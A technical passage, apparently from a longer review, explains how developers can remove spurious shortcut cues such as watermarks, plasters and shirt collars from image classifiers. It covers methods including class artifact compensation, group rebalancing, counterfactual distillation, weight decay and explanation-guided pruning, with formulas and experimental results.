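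Deleting the images after training is much less effective. Yang and colleagues took networks that had learned their strongest noise pattern from 3 to 100 images and tried two methods that approximate retraining without those images. One continued training on the remaining data for another 70 rounds, as long as the original training. The other used influence functions, which estimate how the weights would have differed without certain examples. Both methods used the exact list of images with the pattern, yet the spurious scores stayed about the same.

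The failure of continued training makes sense, because once no image contains the cue, no counterexamples push its weight down. Deleting the images with the cue before training prevents the network from learning the cue from them, but does little to remove the cue once the network has learned it.

### Adding the cue to every class

Developers can create the missing counterexamples by pasting the cue onto images of other classes. Anders and colleagues call their version *augmentative class artifact compensation*. They cut the cue out of an affected image, blend it into training images of all classes, and continue training the existing network.

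If the watermark is on 20% of the horse images, adding it to 20% of the others makes it useless for predicting the label. In PASCAL VOC 2007, that means marking about 945 of the 4,724 training images without horses. If only four horse images had the watermark, marking about 66 of the others would be enough. A rarer cue therefore requires editing fewer images, provided that someone has found it.

The method worked well on the coloured digits. After further training with the colour on 20% of every digit's images, all the networks were about 99% accurate even when every test digit had the colour, including those whose accuracy had previously dropped to 10%.

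Results on ImageNet were more mixed. Anders and colleagues trained a VGG16 for ten more rounds on 100 classes with added marks, and compared it with a copy trained the same way without them. When every validation image carried the cue, the repaired network was much more accurate than the copy for the Chinese carton watermark and the jigsaw cutting pattern, and slightly more accurate for the mannequin head. The jigsaw pattern still reduced its accuracy to about 50%. The repair made little or no difference for the garbage truck watermark, the rounded corners and the small carton logo, but these marks had hardly lowered accuracy before the repair. None of the repairs visibly lowered accuracy on clean images.

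Pasting is harder when a cue's appearance varies, as with a mannequin head that appears at different positions and angles. So Anders and colleagues also added cues to the network's internal activations. They trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without the cue, and used its weights as the direction that represents the cue. During further training, they mixed this direction into the activations of half the images and updated only the later layers, so that the direction would still represent the cue.

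The best layer for removing a cue depended on the cue. The jigsaw pattern was easiest to remove at the input and the mannequin head at a late layer. For a coloured pattern on ocarinas, the method did not fully reduce the relevance on the pattern, perhaps because the pattern varied too much or the examples did not define it precisely enough.

### Suppressing the cue's direction

*Projective class artifact compensation* uses the same kind of direction but needs no further training. It adds a step to the network that gives every image the same value along the cue's direction. If $a$ is the list of activations at some layer, $v$ is the cue's direction with length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue, the new activations are

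$$a' = a - v\,v^\top(a - z).$$

Suppose a layer has two units, one for horses and one for watermarks, and that $z = (2, 0)$. If $v = (0, 1)$, the repair changes the activations for a watermarked horse from $(4, 3)$ to $(4, 0)$, which is what the network would have computed without the mark. But if the estimated direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the repair also changes the activations for a horse without a watermark, from $(4, 0)$ to $(3.28, -0.96)$, which removes part of the evidence for a horse.

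Such errors are more likely when a cue is rare, because few images are available for estimating its direction. One way to estimate it is to subtract the average activations of unmarked images from those of marked ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses an equivalent formula and cites evidence that it is less affected by noise than a linear classifier's weights are.

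Suppose that the cue shifts the activations by a distance $\Delta$, that other differences between images have a standard deviation of $\tau$ in each of $D$ dimensions, and that there are $m$ marked images and many unmarked ones. If the output responds to the cue along its true direction, the projection removes roughly

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2 + D\tau^2/m}$$

of the cue's effect. With $D = 512$ and $\Delta = 10\tau$, that is 92% for 57 marked images but only 44% for four. These values are only illustrative, since real activations don't vary equally and independently in every dimension.

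Rare cues also tend to come from a single source, so the marked images may have more in common than the mark. Every "stole" image with rounded corners, for example, showed the same person in the same blue stole. The projection reduced the relevance on the corners at an early layer, but at a late layer it mainly reduced the relevance on the stole itself, which the network is supposed to use. A direction estimated from one photographer's horse photos could also include the riding arena.

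#### Results on skin lesions and faces

Anders and colleagues tried the projection on a network that diagnoses skin lesions. In its training data, coloured plasters appear only in pictures of melanocytic naevi, which are benign moles. A network that treats a plaster as a sign of a benign mole could therefore miss a cancer.

They added the plaster direction to every image's activations at a late layer. The average probability for the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, while the average for "naevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. With the projection also applied, the averages returned to 0.96 and 0.52.

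This recovery is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projection removes the same direction that the test added and would largely succeed even if that direction had nothing to do with plasters. Anders and colleagues recognised this problem and also examined heatmaps of real images, where relevance moved from the plasters to the moles. Inserting real plasters into pictures of other lesions would have been a better test.

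The projection worked less well on a network that classified faces as male or female with 94% accuracy, partly by using shirt collars as a sign of "male". The researchers estimated the collar direction from pictures of men, since few women in the dataset wore collars. The projection reduced the relevance assigned to men's collars but did not reliably do so for women, whom the shortcut harmed. It also suppressed visible ears as a cue, since they often appeared with collars.

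Overall accuracy fell because the projection introduced more errors than it corrected. It corrected a larger percentage of the wrong answers than the percentage of right answers it made wrong, but the network had far more right answers to begin with.

The projection also applies to every class, although a cue that is spurious for one class may be a core feature of another. A later variant instead trains the model further with a penalty added to the training error. The penalty is the square of the change in class scores that a small step along $v$ would cause at the chosen layer. Developers can restrict it to certain classes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that the variant's developers found it usually works better than the projection, but it still depends on an accurate direction.

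### Balancing groups with only a few images

Many standard remedies for spurious correlations divide the training images by class and cue, then give the groups equal influence. By the 20% estimate, and assuming perfect exclusivity, the groups for the horse watermark are:

| Training images | With watermark | Without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 57 | 230 |
| No horse | 0 | 4,724 |

The group that contradicts the shortcut is empty, so the groups cannot be balanced. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with equally many images from each group. If the developers found three watermarked images without horses, that set would have 12 images, three from each of the four groups, while the last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 weights for each class. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the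 method's original experiments used a balanced set a quarter the size of the training data.

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* keeps all the images but gives more weight to groups with large errors. A large network can memorise the three images, which reduces their training errors to nearly zero. The method then stops giving their group extra weight, although the network may still classify any new watermarked picture as a horse.

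Choosing the settings is also a problem. Developers normally compare settings by accuracy on held-out images, but accuracy on a group of three images can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. The same study found that having so few images in the smallest groups made both model selection and tuning unreliable. Many of the methods also need group labels, which SpRAy struggled to supply when the imbalance was severe.

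#### Generating the missing images

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* can work even when a group is empty:

1. For each training image, an image generator looks for a small, realistic change that makes the classifier switch its label.
2. A person, or a reference model that stands in for one, checks whether the object itself has changed.
3. If only a spurious feature has changed, the new image joins the training set under its original label.
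4. The classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the process can start again.

If the generator changes the model's prediction from "dog" to "horse" by adding a watermark to a dog picture, the result is the kind of image that was missing from the training data. The person doesn't need to know about the watermark beforehand. As training progresses, the share of changes that alter the object itself should rise, and developers can use this share to track progress without labelling groups.

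*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five methods on small datasets with strong spurious correlations and found this one the most consistently effective. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also led the method's development, so independent confirmation would be useful.

The study is about common cues with rare exceptions, whereas the horse watermark is itself rare. To find the watermark shortcut, the method would need a generator that can draw the mark, and the generator may not learn this from 57 images. The method also needs many generated images when there are many classes, because each image tests only one change of label.

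### Weight decay and noise against an unknown cue

When nobody knows the cue, developers can still discourage the network from relying on rare features in general. *Weight decay* adds a penalty proportional to the squared weights. In the least-squares model, a penalty of $\lambda w^2$ changes the learned effect to

$$ws = r\,\frac{\gamma s^2}{\gamma s^2 + \sigma^2 + \lambda}.$$

Adding random noise with variance $\lambda$ to the feature during training has the same effect on the weight in this model. The following values assume $s^2 = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and treat each feature separately:

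| Penalty $\lambda$ | Feature on 1.1% of images | Feature on 50% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% of $r$ | 99.8% of $r$ |
| 10 | 50% of $r$ | 98% of $r$ |
| 100 | 10% of $r$ | 83% of $r$ |

A moderate penalty weakens the rare feature considerably but hardly affects the common one. However, the formula doesn't depend on whether a feature is spurious. If 1.1% of the images show a horse from behind, the penalty weakens the features that identify those horses just as much.

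Yang and colleagues tested weight decay and input noise on networks trained with 1 to 100 altered images. The cues were the strongest of their small marks and their strongest noise pattern. At a suitable strength, both methods lowered the spurious score and raised cue-inserted accuracy without losing much clean accuracy, but neither fully stopped the networks from learning the cue. The published curves average over all numbers of altered images, so they do not show whether the methods still help with 100.

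*Gradient clipping*, which limits the size of each training update, did not reduce reliance on the cue without also lowering accuracy. One likely reason is that clipping usually applies to a whole batch of images. It makes the update smaller without changing its direction, so the cue's weight still gets the same share.

Yang and colleagues also discuss differential privacy, a form of training that ensures that data from one person or a small group cannot change the model much. It provably limits how much a network learns from a few images with a cue, but it requires noise during training and may greatly reduce accuracy. It also limits learning from a few images with a valid but unusual feature just as much.

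The strength of these methods is hard to choose in practice. Yang and colleagues had planted the cue, so they could measure reliance on it at each strength. Developers who don't know the cue see only the clean accuracy, which usually gives them no reason to accept a stronger penalty.

### Pruning a model from a third party

A third party's model may have learned a shortcut from its training data, but someone who uses the model may have only some clean images of their own and no way to search the original data for the cue or retrain the model without it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that even models with billions of parameters, trained on very large, varied datasets, can learn spurious features.

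Linhardt and colleagues developed *explanation-guided exposure minimisation* for this situation. The user first checks that the model's predictions and heatmaps on the clean images are sensible. The method then weakens the parts of the network that these images hardly use, on the assumption that an unseen shortcut may depend on those parts.

#### The scaling rule

Consider a unit with activation $a$ and a weight $w$ that connects it to a unit in the next layer. In LRP and similar methods, its contribution to an explanation is proportional to $a\,w\,d$, where $d$ depends on the later layers. The method looks for a new weight that keeps these contributions close to the original ones on the clean images, while reducing how strongly the network could respond to the unit on any image. If $w_{\text{old}}$ is the original weight and E is the average over the clean images, it minimises

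$$\mathrm{E}\bigl[(a\,w\,d - a\,w_{\text{old}}\,d)^2\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathrm{E}\bigl[(w\,d)^2\bigr].$$

If $a$ and $d$ are independent, setting the derivative to zero gives $\mathrm{E}[a^2](w - w_{\text{old}}) + \lambda w = 0$. The new weight is therefore $c\,w_{\text{old}}$, with

$$c = \frac{\mathrm{E}[a^2]}{\mathrm{E}[a^2] + \lambda}.$$

Since $c$ is the same for all of a unit's outgoing weights, it is enough to multiply the unit's activation by $c$.

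For $\lambda = 0.5$, a unit with a mean square of 4 on the clean images keeps 0.89 of its activation. A unit that responds to watermarks might have a mean square of 0.01 on the same images and keep 0.02 of its activation. Suppose another unit responds to horses seen from behind, with an activation of 2 on one clean image in 200 and zero on the rest. Its mean square is 0.02, so the rule cuts its activation to 0.04 of the original, even though it detects a valid feature.

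The rule resembles weight decay, but the clean images let it shrink a rare cue more than a valid feature. In the earlier example with $s^2 = 1{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, weight decay reduces a rare cue and a valid feature of the same frequency equally, to 50% of $r$. In the clean images, the cue's unit has only noise, with a mean square of 1, so pruning leaves 9% of its activation. The unit for a valid feature that appears in 1.1% of the clean images has a mean square of 12, so it keeps 55%.

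This advantage disappears if the user's sample doesn't include the valid feature. A feature on 1.1% of a class's images has a 76% chance of being absent from a random sample of 25, but less than a 0.1% chance of being absent from a sample of 700. Linhardt and colleagues varied the sample from 25 to 700 images per class. Even small samples usually made the model more robust to the cue, but clean accuracy tended to suffer. Larger samples helped, except with the altered digits and in one of the carton tests.

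#### Principal components

Scaling individual units doesn't work if the same unit responds to both horses and watermarks. Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed a version that projects each image's activations onto the principal components of the clean images' activations, scales each component with the same formula, and converts the result back into unit activations.

Suppose two units always rise and fall together on clean horse images, but a watermark activates only the second. Both units have large mean squares, so scaling them separately would leave the shortcut almost intact. The clean images vary only along one principal component, $(1, 1)$. A watermark that adds $(0, 2)$ to the activations adds $(1, 1)$ along this direction and $(-1, 1)$ at right angles to it. Strong pruning of the principal components removes the $(-1, 1)$ part but keeps the $(1, 1)$ part.

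The watermark in this example loses part of its influence, but what remains has the same effect on the rest of the network as a slightly clearer horse would. Linhardt and colleagues give this kind of overlap as one reason their method usually doesn't remove a cue completely.

#### Tests on four kinds of cue

The researchers tested the method on cues with very different class prevalences. They gave it up to 700 correctly classified images per class, none containing the cue, then compared accuracy on clean images with accuracy on images where the cue had been inserted. The carton and mountain bike tests used publicly available networks that had learned their shortcuts from ImageNet.

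| Task | Cue | Class prevalence | Result of the principal-component version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing skin lesions | Coloured patch | 1.5% | Cue-inserted accuracy rose by more than 10 points |
| Mountain bike or tandem | Grey frame | 2.8% | No gain |
| Carton or a similar object (three tests) | Watermark and web address | 43.8% | Best method, except with the cue inserted for cartons and envelopes |
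| Handwritten digits | Three pixels in a corner | 70% | Nearly the same accuracy with and without the cue |

The skin-lesion result is the most encouraging for rare cues. The principal-component version kept its accuracy on clean images and was the only method to gain more than 10 points on images with the cue inserted, although the patches still had some effect. Ordinary retraining on the clean images raised clean accuracy but left accuracy with the cue inserted practically unchanged. As with deleting images after training, clean images alone provided little training signal for unlearning the cue.

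In the mountain-bike case, none of the methods improved on the original network's accuracy when the cue was inserted. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame already had little effect, so the gain in robustness did not make up for the loss of useful features. The frame is on 2.8% of the mountain-bike images, which would be about 36 of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. This rarity may be why the network relied on it so little.

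These tests do not show how the method's benefit depends on the cue's prevalence, because they also differ in the cue's size and visibility, the network and the dataset. To isolate the effect of prevalence, researchers would have to train the same network with the same cue at several frequencies and then prune each version.

In an additional test, Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to 25% of the positive film reviews in the training data. When every test review contained this sentence, the model's accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Pruning raised it to 88.8%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.4% to 90.1%.

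The model split "unrefined" into pieces and relied mainly on one of them, "fine". When the researchers left out "unrefined", the model did not learn the shortcut, even though the sentence was just as common.

#### Choosing how much to prune

Stronger pruning removes more of an unknown cue but also more valid features, and the user can measure only the second effect. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on held-out clean images by no more than 5%. They recommend a limit between 1% and 5%, but this is a rule of thumb from their experiments. A different limit would have worked better on some datasets, and too much pruning lowered accuracy both with and without the cue.

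Average accuracy can also hide which groups a cue harms. The researchers pruned a network that recognises blond hair in celebrity portraits, using 200 images per class on which its heatmaps highlighted the hair. The original network treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and pruning weakened this effect. The pruned network recognised more of the blond men and more of the blond people wearing neckties, while overall recall hardly changed.

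However, the pruned network found fewer of the blond people who wore hats or appeared in blurry pictures. Their hair is harder to see, so the original network had probably relied more on other, weakly related features. Before accepting a pruned model, users should therefore separately check unusual but valid images, such as horses seen from behind or partly hidden by a fence.

Linhardt and colleagues also suggest comparing the original and pruned models' outputs after deployment. A large disagreement on an image means the image contains something the pruning suppressed, which could be a spurious cue or a valid feature missing from the clean sample. Users who inspect these images may find the first examples of a cue that was absent from their own data, and can then test it directly.
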